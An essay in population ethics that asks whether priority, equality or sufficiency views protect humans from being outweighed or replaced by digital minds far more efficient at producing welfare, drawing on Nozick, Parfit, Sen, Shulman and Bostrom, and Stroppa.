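# Do priority, equality or sufficiency protect humans from replacement by far happier digital minds?

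## Super-beneficiaries and the three choices they pose

Utilitarian theories hold that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of welfare, meaning how well lives go for those who live them. An old objection concerns beings who get far more welfare out of food, energy or money than anyone else does. If such beings exist, the greatest sum may come from giving them everything, or, if someone could make them, from making them in place of the people who would otherwise have lived. For decades philosophers treated this as a puzzle about imaginary creatures. More recently some have applied it to digital minds, which would run on computers and might one day be far happier than humans and cost much less to keep.

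Many philosophers who share the utilitarian concern for welfare also care about who gets it. They have revised utilitarianism in three main ways, by giving priority to the worse off, valuing equality, or setting a threshold for having enough. We might naturally hope that one of these revisions would protect humans from super-beneficiaries.

### Welfare as a sum

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. Hedonists count pleasure and the absence of pain. Preference theorists count the satisfaction of a person's desires. Defenders of objective lists count goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, whose value does not depend wholly on what the person feels about them. The arguments about super-beneficiaries need only one thing from any of these accounts, which is that welfare comes in amounts that allow comparison between one being and another. Suppose it does, and let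 zero mark a life that is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. Total utilitarianism then ranks outcomes by

W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ,

where w₁ is the first being's welfare, w₂ the second's, and so on through everyone who ever exists.

A gain of ten units adds ten to W whether it goes to someone in misery or someone in bliss. A new life at welfare ten also adds ten. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit called this view the Impersonal Total Principle. He chose the word "impersonal" because principles of this type do not concern what is good or bad for the particular people whom an act affects.

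### The utility monster

Robert Nozick gave the objection its name in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined "utility monsters", who gain enormously more utility (welfare) from any sacrifice by others than those others lose. Every transfer to a monster raises W, so utilitarianism seems to require that everyone else be sacrificed in "the monster's maw". The example is part of a wider argument about rights. An introduction to Nozick from Essential Scholars (2022) explains that the inviolability of persons makes no sense on a theory that only weighs total good against total bad, since sacrificing one person will sometimes benefit several others.

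The monster need not be happy. Giving it resources raises the total most because it gains so much from each extra unit, and a being could gain a great deal while remaining worse off than everyone around it. Parfit nevertheless assumed that the monster would have a superb life, and answered that nobody can imagine one superb enough. If several billion people lived on starvation rations and one monster had everything else, a small fraction of its resources would relieve all their wretchedness. For the total to be higher when the monster keeps those resources, its life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as that of anyone we know. Parfit compared this gap to the one between the best human lives and the life of a barely conscious oyster. He called the case a "deep impossibility", meaning that it would require a major change in the laws of nature, including the laws of human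 nature. He doubted that our intuitions about such a god-like being carry much force, but allowed that even deeply impossible cases partly test a moral principle.

Parfit then compared ten billion people who have excellent lives with a population Z, whose members have lives barely worth living but are so numerous that their total welfare is greater. W ranks Z higher. Parfit named this result the Repugnant Conclusion and described Z as "another Utility Monster". This one is easy to imagine, because it requires only a great many drab lives. Parfit conceded that nobody could in practice maximize total welfare this way with finite resources, but he regarded that as a merely technical obstacle.

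Chappell's *Negative Utility Monsters* (2021) tries to repair Nozick's version by starting the monster in enormous suffering instead of at an ordinary human level. There is no plausible limit to how bad a sum of suffering can be, so the possible gains are huge without any appeal to unimaginable bliss. A reader who would refuse to feed a blissful monster may well agree to rescue a tormented one. Anyone who gives extra weight to the worse off has still more reason to agree, so what the three revisions imply depends a good deal on whether the being that uses resources most efficiently is also the happy one.

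### From monsters to digital minds

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argued that engineers could one day build something close to Nozick's monster. They considered that name pejorative and used "super-beneficiaries" for beings that are superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. (Their "super-patients" are different: beings whose interests would count for more because of a higher moral status, even if those interests are no stronger.) Parfit's claim that such a monster is deeply impossible depended on the limits of human nature, which a digital mind need not share.

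Shulman and Bostrom list nine routes to super-beneficiaries, five of which matter most here. Software copies quickly and exactly, so a handful of digital minds could grow into an enormous population within a fraction of a human lifetime. A digital mind may need far less income than a human for an equally good life, since it needs no housing or transport and doesn't fall ill. Faster hardware could let it experience thousands of subjective years in one calendar year. Designers might give it more intense pleasures than any human brain can produce, whereas human evolution favoured intense pleasure less than intense pain. They might also give it desires that take no resources to satisfy, such as a desire that at least fourteen stars exist. The other four routes are longer-lasting enjoyment, stronger preferences, superhuman achievement and friendship, and minds of a more efficient size than ours.

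This variety strengthens the case. A hedonist can dismiss the desires that take few resources to satisfy, and a preference theorist can dismiss the intense pleasures, but each must still answer the other routes. Several of the routes are open to doubt individually. David Mathers, who examined the chapter for the research group Arb, pointed out that it offers little argument and no source for the claim that digital minds will be cheap to maintain. In *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, Mathers (2022) was also sceptical about more intense pleasures. It is hard to explain what makes one being's pleasure stronger than another's, and he thinks one of the best explanations would imply that every conscious mind has the same maximum intensity of pleasure.

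### One being or many

Mathers's first objection matters most for what follows. Shulman and Bostrom define a super-beneficiary by how efficiently an individual turns resources into welfare, but the first way they list to create one is fast copying. A large number of digital minds may together have more welfare than humans, just as a populous country may have more than a small one. This does not show that digital minds, individually or as a group, turn resources into welfare more efficiently than humans do. Mathers allowed that the problem might only be where the passage on copying appears.

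Digital minds may need so little energy that many could live on what supports one human. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds running for a year, which is 120 months of digital life for one month of human life. Each digital mind may be no happier than a human, and none outweighs a human individually, but the group gets 120 times as much life from the same energy. A being can therefore be superhumanly efficient in two ways. Its life can be worth many human lives, as with Nozick's monster (individual outweighing), or it can use so few resources that many others like it can exist, as in Parfit's population Z (collective outweighing). A distributive theory that blocks one kind of outweighing may not block the other.

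Experts expect digital minds to have very large welfare capacity collectively sooner than individually. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 experts. Their median estimate was that, ten years after the first digital mind, minds with over 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human would account for 7.5 per cent of all digital welfare, and the most common answer was 0 per cent. Yet the median respondent thought that digital minds together could match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one. The sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are important.

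Every argument of this kind depends on the beings in question having welfare. Machines without welfare add nothing to W, however cheap or numerous they are. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin note in *Digital Minds* that some theories of consciousness rule out digital minds and others permit them. But welfare may not require consciousness. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) observes that a digital mind might lack many conscious experiences and still have strong desires, which could be enough on a preference theory. Caviola and Saad's respondents, however, gave a median probability of only 10 per cent that a computer system could have welfare without any capacity for experience.

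### Sharing, creating, replacing

Discussions of super-beneficiaries often conflate three choices. The first, sharing, is how to divide resources among humans and super-beneficiaries who all exist. The second, creating, is whether to bring super-beneficiaries into existence. The third, replacing, is whether super-beneficiaries should exist instead of humans. In an example that helps distinguish them, there are 100 humans, each at welfare 100, and the resources that sustain one human could instead sustain ten super-beneficiaries, each at welfare 10,000.

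The first choice is how to share resources. Suppose that the 100 humans and 1,000 super-beneficiaries all exist, that there are enough resources for only one group, and that whoever goes without ends up at zero. Giving everything to the humans yields 10,000 units of welfare, while giving everything to the super-beneficiaries yields 10,000,000. Any mixed division yields less than that, because moving a human's portion to super-beneficiaries loses 100 units and gains 100,000, down to the last human. Shulman and Bostrom likewise conclude that, from a simple utilitarian standpoint, once super-beneficiaries exist we ought to transfer all resources to them and let humanity perish if it is no longer useful to them. They themselves favour a compromise that reserves a tiny share for humans.

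People who reject utilitarianism still face the problem. Many hold that nobody may seize a person's property merely because someone else would benefit more from it, but most of them also accept some public aid. Shulman and Bostrom consider a universal basic income in a society with a huge digital population. An equal stipend for everyone would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. A stipend that aimed at equal benefits would go mostly to digital minds, because the money that keeps a human alive for a day could support a digital mind for a year. Mathers replied that a fair state need not pay everyone the same, since many states already pay disability benefits only to some citizens and few people call this unjust. His reply supports a higher payment for humans, who need more to survive, but it does not settle whether the state could afford that payment once digital minds had multiplied.

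Creating super-beneficiaries raises different issues. Suppose that the 100 humans keep all they have and some spare resources would sustain ten super-beneficiaries. Adding them raises the total from 10,000 to 110,000 and, for the moment, takes nothing from any human. On many views that value good new lives, failing to create such beings on a large scale would be a grave loss. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, in a passage that Shulman and Bostrom discuss, argues that humans have a reason not to create them, because once they exist they may have a dominant claim on scarce resources. People who would happily create super-beneficiaries may therefore find that they have committed themselves to sharing on ruinous terms.

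The replacement choice is between a world of 100 humans and a world of 1,000 super-beneficiaries that uses the same resources. The totals are again 10,000 and 10,000,000. Beneficent Replacement is the judgement that such a swap makes the world better. Nobody has to die early, since humans might have fewer children while digital minds took over the resources those children would have used. A ban on killing would therefore not settle how the two worlds rank, which is what the three revisions are meant to improve.

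The arithmetic is the same for sharing and replacing, but the populations differ. Sharing involves a fixed population, in which the same individuals exist whatever we choose, so anyone who loses out is worse off than she might have been. Creating and replacing involve variable populations, in which the choice affects who exists or how many do. A child who is never born does not have a worse life than she would otherwise have had. Parfit argued that an outcome can be worse even if it is worse for no one, while others have tied the badness of outcomes more closely to the people in them. A theory that works well for a fixed population may therefore need an extra rule, or give an unwelcome answer, when the choice determines who will exist.

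The super-beneficiaries in the example have a thousand times the humans' total welfare because each has 100 times a human's welfare and there are ten of them for every human. The same total of 10,000,000 could instead belong to a single being, which would be purely individual outweighing, or to 100,000 digital minds at the ordinary human level of 100, which would be purely collective outweighing. Total utilitarians must rank all three worlds as equally good, but people who care how welfare is distributed can rank them differently.

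Prioritarians hold that a gain in welfare matters more the worse off its recipient is, so they add up welfare after applying a function that flattens as welfare rises. Egalitarians hold that it is bad in itself if some are worse off than others. Sufficientarians hold that bringing beings up to a threshold of having enough takes priority over gains above it. In the running example the humans are by far the worse off, so at first sight each of these views should help them, most clearly when humans and super-beneficiaries coexist and need the same resources.

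## Priority when humans and super-beneficiaries both exist

The philosopher Thomas Nagel imagined a parent with two children, one healthy and happy, the other living with a painful disability. The family could move to a city, where the disabled child would receive special treatment, or to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish. The healthy child would gain substantially more from the suburb than the disabled child would from the city. Nagel still thought it more urgent to help the disabled child, although he allowed that other considerations might outweigh this urgency.

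Parfit (1991), in *Equality or Priority?*, assigned welfare levels to the choice. In the city the healthy child would be at 20 and the disabled child at 10, while in the suburb they would be at 25 and 9. Utilitarians would choose the suburb because its total is higher, 34 against 30. Nagel called choosing the city egalitarian, but Parfit pointed out that a parent could choose it without valuing equality, if she thinks that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. He compared this to people high on a mountain, who find it harder to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. Likewise, the disabled child has a strong claim because his own welfare is low, and he would have the same claim if he were an only child.

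Parfit's figures stand for welfare, so a rise from 99 to 100 is as large a benefit as a rise from 9 to 10. Utilitarians already accept that a sum of money usually does a poor person more good than a rich one. Prioritarians add that even an equal gain in welfare matters more when it goes to whoever is worse off. Super-beneficiaries may be far better off than humans and still gain more from each unit of resources. In that case, the utilitarian reason for helping the worse off disappears and only the prioritarian one remains.

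### The prioritarian formula

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), prioritarians rank outcomes by

P = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ),

where the priority function g turns each being's lifetime welfare into its contribution to the value of the outcome. This function is strictly increasing, so more welfare always adds value. It is also strictly concave, which means that the curve bends over and each further unit of welfare adds less than the one before. If g were a straight line, P would rank outcomes just as the utilitarian sum W does. Many curves are increasing and concave, so prioritarianism is a family of rankings whose members differ in how much priority they give.

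Three axioms separate this family from its rivals when the population is fixed. Under the Pigou-Dalton axiom, moving welfare from a better-off being to a worse-off one improves the outcome if the second gains exactly what the first loses, the gap between them shrinks and the transfer affects nobody else. For example, if four people have welfare levels of 10, 2, 25 and 5, moving three units from the first to the second puts them at 7, 5, 25 and 5, which is better. Utilitarians would be indifferent, because the sum is 42 either way.

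Separability requires that the ranking of two outcomes not depend on the welfare of beings who are equally well off in both. Suppose an outcome with four people all at 5 is better than one with the first at 10, the second at 3 and the other two still at 5. Then the first outcome must also be better if the other two people are instead at 80 and 30 in both outcomes. Without this axiom, a choice that affects only people alive today could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

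Continuity requires that if one outcome is better than another, it stays better after sufficiently small changes in everyone's welfare. This excludes leximin, which compares outcomes by their worst-off members and uses the second worst off only to break a tie. Under leximin, sparing the worst-off person a slightly worse headache could take precedence over curing any number of slightly better-off people of a serious chronic illness.

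A ranking that satisfies all three axioms must be prioritarian if it also meets some weaker conditions. One of these, Anonymity, is that it makes no difference which individual has which level of well-being. Humans therefore get no extra weight for being human and can benefit from priority only by being worse off. Prioritarians have mostly written about human populations, but their formula can also be applied to digital minds because the mathematics doesn't depend on what the beings are made of.

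The Pigou-Dalton principle applies only to transfers that preserve total welfare, so it does not by itself show that super-beneficiaries should give anything up. Moving resources from a super-beneficiary to a human may reduce the super-beneficiary's welfare by a thousand units for each unit the human gains. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how concave g is.

### How much priority

A standard family of curves makes the degree of bending explicit:

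g(w) = w^(1−η)/(1−η), or g(w) = log w when η = 1.

The number η (eta) measures how strong the priority is. At η = 0 the view is utilitarian. For larger values, doubling a being's welfare divides the importance of its next unit of welfare by 2^η, so that unit counts half as much at η = 1 and a quarter as much at η = 2.

Choosing the city in Nagel's case requires quite strong priority. With Parfit's figures, both the square root curve (η = 0.5) and the logarithm favour the suburb, and the city is better only if η exceeds about 1.9. This is because the healthy child would gain five units from the suburb and the disabled child one from the city, while the healthy child is only two or three times as well off. Parfit warned that such figures are less precise than they look, so they cannot fix a value for η. They do show that a person who prefers the city is doing more than breaking ties in favour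 of the worse off.

A much weaker priority is enough to favour the worse-off person in an example from Arneson's *Prioritarianism*. Dolores, who is mentally ill and homeless on and off, has a lifetime welfare of 800. Felicity, who is rich and loved and takes great delight in a new yacht when she already owns about a hundred, has 10,000. You can give one of them a bowl of ice cream, which would add one unit to Dolores's welfare or three to Felicity's. Arneson would give it to Dolores, and any η above about 0.44 supports this choice. At η = 2, one unit for Dolores would count as much as 156 for Felicity. Readers may well find such strong priority excessive, even if they would choose the city for Nagel's family.

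These calculations require a scale of welfare whose units are the same size throughout. Otsuka, in *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility*, points out that Parfit puts numbers on benefits without explaining what makes one benefit larger than another. The zero point also matters, because adding ten to each of Parfit's figures leaves every benefit the same size, but the city then wins only if η exceeds about 3.2. John Broome has questioned whether prioritarianism differs from utilitarianism, since anyone could rename g(w) "welfare" and add it up. The usual reply is that a measure of welfare must be plausible independently of the moral ranking it is used to derive. Anyone who describes a super-beneficiary as a thousand times as efficient as a human, and then gives its gains less weight, relies on such a measure.

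Otsuka proposes measuring a person's welfare by their ideally rational, self-interested preferences. His main argument is that priority then gives the wrong answer when only one person's interests are at stake. Suppose that a parent has a single child with an even chance of developing the disability, who would gain slightly more from the suburb if healthy than from the city if disabled. On the simplest prioritarian approach to risk, the parent should choose the city because the child would be worse off if disabled. Otsuka replies that the parent may choose the suburb, since a rational child concerned for his own interests would prefer it. He agrees that a second child with competing interests would add a reason that this case lacks. His objection therefore leaves room for helping humans who compete with super-beneficiaries, but the reason would come from the comparison between them.

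### The better converter of resources

Philosophers and economists worried about efficient converters of resources before anyone applied the problem to digital minds. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, compared a disabled person with a "pleasure-wizard" who gets twice as much utility from any given income. A utilitarian dividing a fixed sum would give the pleasure-wizard more of it, leaving the disabled person doubly worse off, with less income and less utility from the same income. Sen's complaint was about people who are worse off overall and also gain less from extra resources, which is the position of humans who live beside super-beneficiaries. He did not claim that disabled people always gain less, and where they gain more a utilitarian will favour them.

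Sen (1974), in *Rawls versus Bentham*, had already turned this concern into a condition called the Weak Equity Axiom. If one person is worse off than another whenever the two have the same income, the best division of a fixed income must give the first no less than the second. Sen's original 1973 version was stricter and required that the first receive more. He proved that utilitarianism can violate the axiom. If one person's welfare is always a fixed fraction of what another's would be at the same income, and each benefits less from extra income the more they have, total welfare is greatest when the last unit of income benefits both equally. This requires giving more income to the person who gets more welfare from the same income.

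In the 1979 lecture, Sen conceded that the axiom is stronger than he needed for his objection. A view that gives some weight to low welfare and some to efficiency would already reject the utilitarian formula, even if it still gave more to the better converter. Prioritarianism is such a view, and whether it satisfies the axiom when super-beneficiaries exist depends on η.

### One human and one super-beneficiary

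Suppose a human with r units of resources has welfare r, and a super-beneficiary with r units has welfare 1,000r. This fits the earlier example, in which 100 units could bring either one human to a welfare of 100 or ten super-beneficiaries to 10,000 each. Both the human and the super-beneficiary exist whatever we choose, and both start with no resources. A utilitarian would give all the resources to the super-beneficiary.

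To find the prioritarian division, let the human have h units and the super-beneficiary s units. One more unit of resources raises the human's welfare by one, which adds about h^(−η) to P. Given to the super-beneficiary, it raises welfare by 1,000, which adds about 1,000 × (1,000s)^(−η). If one addition were larger than the other, moving resources towards that being would improve the outcome, so in the best division they are equal. Solving for the ratio of their resources gives

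s/h = 1,000^((1−η)/η).

This ratio balances efficiency against priority. When the two have equal resources, the super-beneficiary gets 1,000 times as much welfare from the next unit. It is also 1,000 times better off, so each unit of its welfare gets 1/1,000^η of the weight given to the human's. At η = 1 the two effects cancel and each being gets half the resources. The human gets about 0.1 per cent at η = 0.5 and about 97 per cent at η = 2. Sen's Weak Equity Axiom holds here if and only if η is at least 1.

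We can therefore learn little from Arneson's example about how humans would fare. An η of 0.5 is enough to give Dolores the ice cream because Felicity is only three times as efficient. The same η leaves a human almost nothing when the other being is a thousand times as efficient.

When η is greater than 1, a more efficient super-beneficiary receives a smaller share. At η = 2, one a million times as efficient as a human would receive only 0.1 per cent of the resources, because even that would make it very well off. Strong priority therefore handles individual outweighing very well, but it lowers total welfare. If there are 100 units of resources and the super-beneficiary is a thousand times as efficient as the human, the division at η = 2 gives the human a welfare of 97 and the super-beneficiary about 3,065. Giving everything to the super-beneficiary would put it at 100,000. A utilitarian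 would object that the η = 2 division gives up about 97,000 units of welfare to raise one human from 0 to 97.

### Many super-beneficiaries

Now suppose that N super-beneficiaries exist for every human. Separability ensures that the best ratio between any one of them and any one human stays the same, since this ratio does not depend on how many others there are. But each additional super-beneficiary also receives a share. The fraction of all resources that goes to humans becomes

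1/(1 + N × 1,000^((1−η)/η)).

The table gives this fraction for four strengths of priority. The last row is the limit as η grows without bound. In that limit everyone has the same welfare, and leximin would choose the same division.

| Strength of priority | Each super-beneficiary's welfare compared with a human's | N = 1 | N = 10 | N = 1,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.5 | 1,000,000 times | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |
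| η = 1 | 1,000 times | 50% | 9% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| η = 2 | 32 times | 97% | 76% | 3% | 0.003% |
| η without limit | the same | 99.9% | 99% | 50% | 0.1% |

In the example of 100 humans and 1,000 super-beneficiaries, N = 10 and there are 100 units of resources for every human. At η = 2, each human keeps 76 units and loses about a quarter of their welfare. Each super-beneficiary gets 2.4 units, which give it a welfare of about 2,400. Priority of the strength that Nagel's case suggests therefore protects humans tolerably well when there are ten super-beneficiaries for each of them. With the logarithm, at η = 1, each human keeps only 9 units.

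The protection fails as the number of super-beneficiaries grows. At η = 2, humans get less than half of all resources once there are more than about 32 super-beneficiaries per human. Raising η helps only up to a point, because even equal welfare for everyone leaves humans with 0.1 per cent of resources when there are a million super-beneficiaries per human. If total resources are still only 100 units per human, everyone then has a welfare of about 0.1.

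No smooth, increasing and concave g can raise the humans' fraction above this limit, even if it levels off towards a ceiling. The best division gives each super-beneficiary more welfare than each human, because an equally well-off human would gain a thousand times less from the next unit of resources. Each super-beneficiary must therefore have more than a thousandth of a human's resources, so the humans' fraction stays below 1,000/(1,000 + N).

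Prioritarianism is designed to help the worse off, yet it leaves humans little here even though they are worse off than everyone else. At η = 2 each human still receives about 32 times as many resources as each super-beneficiary, but a million small shares use up far more than one large share. Prioritarians give each digital mind that would otherwise have nothing a claim of its own, rather than treating the digital population as one rich rival to humanity. In Matthew Adler's argument for Pigou-Dalton, each individual has a claim to the outcome in which it is better off, and a worse-off individual has a stronger claim than a better-off one with the same amount at stake. A starving super-beneficiary therefore has as strong a claim to a unit of welfare as an equally starving human, and giving it that unit takes a thousandth of the resources.

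Leximin is the strongest form of priority for individuals that a defender could offer. Its critics already find it implausible that large gains for others could never justify a tiny loss for the worst off. Even if humans accepted this feature, they would still receive only a thousandth of the resources. To secure a larger share for humans, a defender must either weigh something other than each individual's welfare, such as the welfare of groups, or limit how many super-beneficiaries come to exist.

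### What the result assumes

The formula ranks outcomes regardless of who owns the resources. Parfit set aside Nozick's view that goods usually come with entitlements attached, and Arneson stipulates that the ice cream is yours to give away. Prioritarians can consistently add that nobody may seize what humans own, even if doing so would produce a better outcome. The figures therefore apply most directly to resources that nobody yet owns or that a state distributes, such as newly settled land or public income.

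The formula also assumes that resources turn into welfare at a constant rate. Shulman and Bostrom expect this to be roughly true of digital minds that buy faster hardware, since the gains are close to linear at low speeds and become more expensive as speeds near the limits of technology. In a large population, each mind would have few resources and so would run at low speeds. Constant returns describe humans less well. A human who receives a small fraction of what she needs dies, so the resources do her little good. Beyond subsistence, extra resources usually benefit her less and less. Somebody who applied the formula to real humans might therefore have to choose between giving them enough to live on and giving them nothing, a choice that the smooth curves in the table don't show.

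The assumption that everyone begins with nothing affects the result even more, because a large number of super-beneficiaries outweighs the priority given to humans when the super-beneficiaries are needy, but not when they are already well off and secure. Suppose every super-beneficiary is already assured of a life at 10,000 and new resources appear. At η = 2, a unit given to a super-beneficiary would add 0.00001 to P, while a unit given to a human at welfare h would add 1/h². Humans should then receive everything until each reaches about 316, whether there are ten super-beneficiaries or a trillion.

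The reverse case is worse for humans. If humans already have a welfare of 100 each and the super-beneficiaries have none, then at η = 2 humans receive no further resources until every super-beneficiary has reached about 3,160. Newly made digital minds might well start with no welfare. Measuring welfare over whole lives makes the problem worse, since a digital mind that has existed for an hour has had very little welfare so far.

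Finally, a small share of resources may still be a lot if the total is large. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that ordinary humans might find 0.01 per cent of all resources over 90 per cent as desirable as having everything, because digital minds could make the world astronomically richer. At η = 2, humans would receive that share if there were about 316,000 super-beneficiaries per human. For that share to give each human 100 units, there would have to be a million units of resources per human, 10,000 times as much as in the example.

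Such growth helps humans only if the digital population does not grow as fast. At η = 2 each human gets about 32 times what each super-beneficiary gets, so if every super-beneficiary has ten units, the humans have 316 each and are better off than before. If copying continues until each super-beneficiary has a tenth of a unit, the humans have about three each. Shulman and Bostrom describe how digital minds might multiply until their wages only just cover the cost of running them. Those wages could be too low for a human to survive on, and digital minds' claims to public support would then be practically insatiable. Under strong priority, human welfare would depend on the resources available per digital mind, so a richer world without limits on copying could leave humans no better off than a poor one.

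## One vast beneficiary and bounded priority

Strong priority protected a human who had to share resources with a single super-beneficiary. But the choice could instead be between a world of humans and a world containing only one super-beneficiary. Luca Stroppa's *The Monstrous Conclusion* (2024) takes its title from the claim that, for any population, there is a better one consisting of a single individual, whom Stroppa calls the Monster.

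"Any population" includes a hundred billion people whose lives are far better than anyone's today, full of pleasure, understanding and friendship, with no pain or cruelty. Most people will find it very hard to believe that the existence of one being alone could be better than that.

Nobody else exists in the Monster's world, so the usual complaints about Nozick's utility monster, that others suffer for its sake and that it lives far above them, do not apply. That world can also have higher total and average welfare than the population it is compared with. Anyone who rejects the Monstrous Conclusion therefore needs another reason to prefer many good lives to one life with enormous welfare.

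### Views that imply it

Total utilitarians must accept the conclusion because any finite population has a finite sum of welfare, which one life could exceed. To outweigh 100 humans at welfare 100, the Monster needs welfare above 10,000. On the average view, it needs only welfare above 100, since the average in a world with one inhabitant is that inhabitant's welfare. Combined views resemble the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones. They don't avoid the conclusion either, because the Monster can exceed any finite population in both total and average welfare.

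Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount from each life's welfare before adding up, so that a life barely worth living does not improve the world. This doesn't limit how much one excellent life can add, and it makes it slightly easier for the Monster to outweigh the humans. With a critical level of 20, the 100 humans are worth 8,000 and the Monster needs welfare above 8,020, because the subtraction applies to it once and to the humans a hundred times. Stroppa argues that person-affecting views, which give special weight to making particular people better or worse off, imply the conclusion too, since the Monster could be a member of the original population who gains more from the change than everyone together had before.

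Parfit's reply to Nozick, that nobody can imagine such a life, could also be raised here. Stroppa answers that nobody can imagine the number of people in Parfit's population Z either, yet we can still understand the claim that no number of drab lives would be enough. We can understand in the same way that no amount of welfare for one being would be enough. The Monster could also just live a very long ordinary life, if each extra year of the same quality adds the same amount of welfare. Someone whose first 80 years amount to a welfare of 100 would overtake the 100 humans after 8,000 years, and a digital mind on fast hardware might live through those years quickly.

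### A limit on welfare itself

One way to avoid this result is to deny that welfare can grow without limit. If no being could have more than 5,000 units, no single being could outweigh the 100 humans on the total view. Any limit, however high, would protect a large enough population from replacement by one being. A limit makes almost no difference on the average view, where one being at 101 units is still better than any number of people at 100.

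Economists often assume that welfare has an upper limit, mainly because this avoids puzzles such as the St Petersburg paradox, in which a gamble has an infinite expected payoff. Stroppa points out that these puzzles have other proposed solutions. Philosophers also disagree about whether a happy life can keep improving forever as it gets longer, and Stroppa finds none of the arguments for a limit convincing. The paper assumes unlimited welfare partly because a theory that works without a limit also works with one. If there is a limit, we can ignore the part of the theory that applies above it.

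The height of the limit matters most for super-beneficiaries. A limit of a million would make no difference to a being at 10,000. A shared maximum intensity of pleasure, which Mathers thought possible, would limit how good any moment could be, but not how many moments a life could contain.

### Priority without a ceiling

Whether priority for the worse off stops the Monster depends on whether g has an upper limit. The square root has no upper limit. Each human at 100 contributes 10, so the 100 humans contribute 1,000, and a Monster with welfare above 1,000,000 contributes more. The logarithm has no upper limit either, but it rises so slowly that the Monster would need a welfare above 10²⁰⁰. Both functions lead to the Monstrous Conclusion, which requires only that some such welfare level exists.

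The stronger curves in the same family do have a ceiling. At η = 2 the curve is −1/w, which rises towards zero without reaching it. But it gives every life a negative value, so adding anyone, however happy, would make the world worse. This doesn't matter for sharing within a fixed population, because adding the same constant to each person's value doesn't change the ranking of distributions. To compare worlds of different sizes, prioritarians must also say which level of welfare has a value of zero.

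### A ceiling on each life

Stroppa defends Asymptotic Prioritarianism, on which g keeps rising with welfare but never reaches a fixed upper limit. Pivato's *Rank-additive population axiology* (2018) had already described it as well known, and "trite", that a bounded curve avoids Nozick's utility monster. Stroppa's contribution is to defend the view and work out its drawbacks.

A simple curve of this kind is

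g(w) = 1 − exp(−w/100).

A life at welfare 0 contributes nothing, a human at 100 contributes 0.63, and a being at 300 contributes 0.95. A super-beneficiary at 10,000 contributes about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ less than 1. No single being can contribute 1, so two humans at 100, who together contribute 1.26, outweigh any super-beneficiary. This holds only if we add the contributions. If we average them, the super-beneficiary's world scores almost 1 and any population of humans at 100 scores 0.63.

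Two humans are enough because the curve divides welfare by 100, but the theory doesn't require that number. If we divide by 10,000 instead, each human contributes about 0.01 and it takes 101 of them to outweigh any possible Monster. Readers who think two is too few may prefer this version, but it gives much less priority to the worse off. A unit of welfare for a human at 100 counts 2.7 times as much as a unit for a super-beneficiary at 10,000, compared with about 10⁴³ times as much on the original curve. A more complicated curve could combine strong priority at low levels with a high ceiling, but a defender would have to justify both features.

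### What the ceiling costs

Someone could accept the Pigou-Dalton axiom and use priority only to break ties between equal benefits. Stroppa thinks that real prioritarians must also give up some total welfare for the sake of the worse off, at every level of welfare. For example, it should be better to give 100 units to someone at 10 than 101 to someone at 1,000, and better to give 100 to someone at 1,000 than 101 to someone at 100,000. Stroppa's principle, Non-trivial Priority throughout the Welfare Range, requires a single multiplier m greater than 1 such that, for any benefit and any recipient, there is some better-off level at which a benefit m times as large would matter less.

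This modest principle implies the Trade-off Condition: for any benefit, any recipient and any k, there is someone so well off that a benefit k times as large would matter less if it went to them. To see why, let m be 1.01 and start with a benefit for one person. There is a better-off person for whom a benefit 1.01 times as large would matter less. Applying the principle again gives a third, still better off, for whom a benefit 1.01² times as large would matter less than the second person's. After 695 steps, the benefit is more than 1,000 times the original, yet it matters less than the original did for the first person. The same reasoning works for any k. With the logarithm, the larger benefit matters less whenever its recipient is more than k times as well off as the first person.

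Asymptotic Prioritarianism implies something stronger. Under the Trade-off Condition we choose k first and then find someone well off enough. Under the Absolute Priority Condition we find the well-off person first, and then no k is large enough. Formally, for every benefit Δ and every level wᵢ there is a higher level wⱼ such that, for all m greater than 1,

g(wᵢ + Δ) − g(wᵢ) > g(wⱼ + mΔ) − g(wⱼ).

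On the curve above, raising a human from 100 to 101 adds about 0.0037. A being at 600 is within 0.0025 of the ceiling, so no benefit to it could matter as much. For the same reason, lowering a super-beneficiary from 10,000 to 600 would be better than denying the human that one unit.

Stroppa argues that any other way for prioritarians to avoid the Monstrous Conclusion would have drawbacks nearly as serious. Suppose that some population, perhaps a hundred billion people with excellent lives, is not worse than any Monster, however happy. If the same people all had lives of suffering, their population would be worse than some Monster. A finite number of small improvements, each to one person, would take them from those lives to the excellent ones. At least one of these improvements must change the population from being worse than some Monster to being worse than none. That small benefit to one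 person therefore matters at least as much as any gain, however large, to the Monster.

The argument shows only that absolute priority must arise at some level of welfare, whereas the Absolute Priority Condition applies at every level. Stroppa prefers the general condition because restricting it would require an arbitrary boundary. A curve that suddenly went flat would also have an arbitrary boundary, and Stroppa criticizes views that give absolute priority to those below a threshold for the same reason.

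Stroppa argues that prioritarians should accept the cost because they are already committed to the Trade-off Condition, and so to sacrificing any amount of welfare for the sake of priority. Yet under the Trade-off Condition alone, a large enough benefit to any super-beneficiary could still outweigh a small one to a human. Stroppa also asks whether, before giving a meal to a hungry child, we need to know how much better off the same resources could make Scrooge McDuck. We surely do not, but the child's hunger may explain why. Even when nobody is in need, the curve above makes one more unit for a being at 10,000 matter more than any gain for a being at 20,000, and it is hard to see why it should.

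### Curves that depend on rank

Pivato wants protection against small groups of utility monsters as well as single ones. His "No utility monsters" axiom requires that, for any number N, some outcome be better than every outcome in which N people all have the same welfare, however high that welfare is. Stroppa considers this too strong as a test of every theory, because it isn't monstrous to think that, for any given alternative, some world of billions of flourishing people would be better. Asymptotic Prioritarianism still passes if it adds up the values of lives, because N + 1 lives close enough to the upper limit on a life's value are worth more than any N lives.

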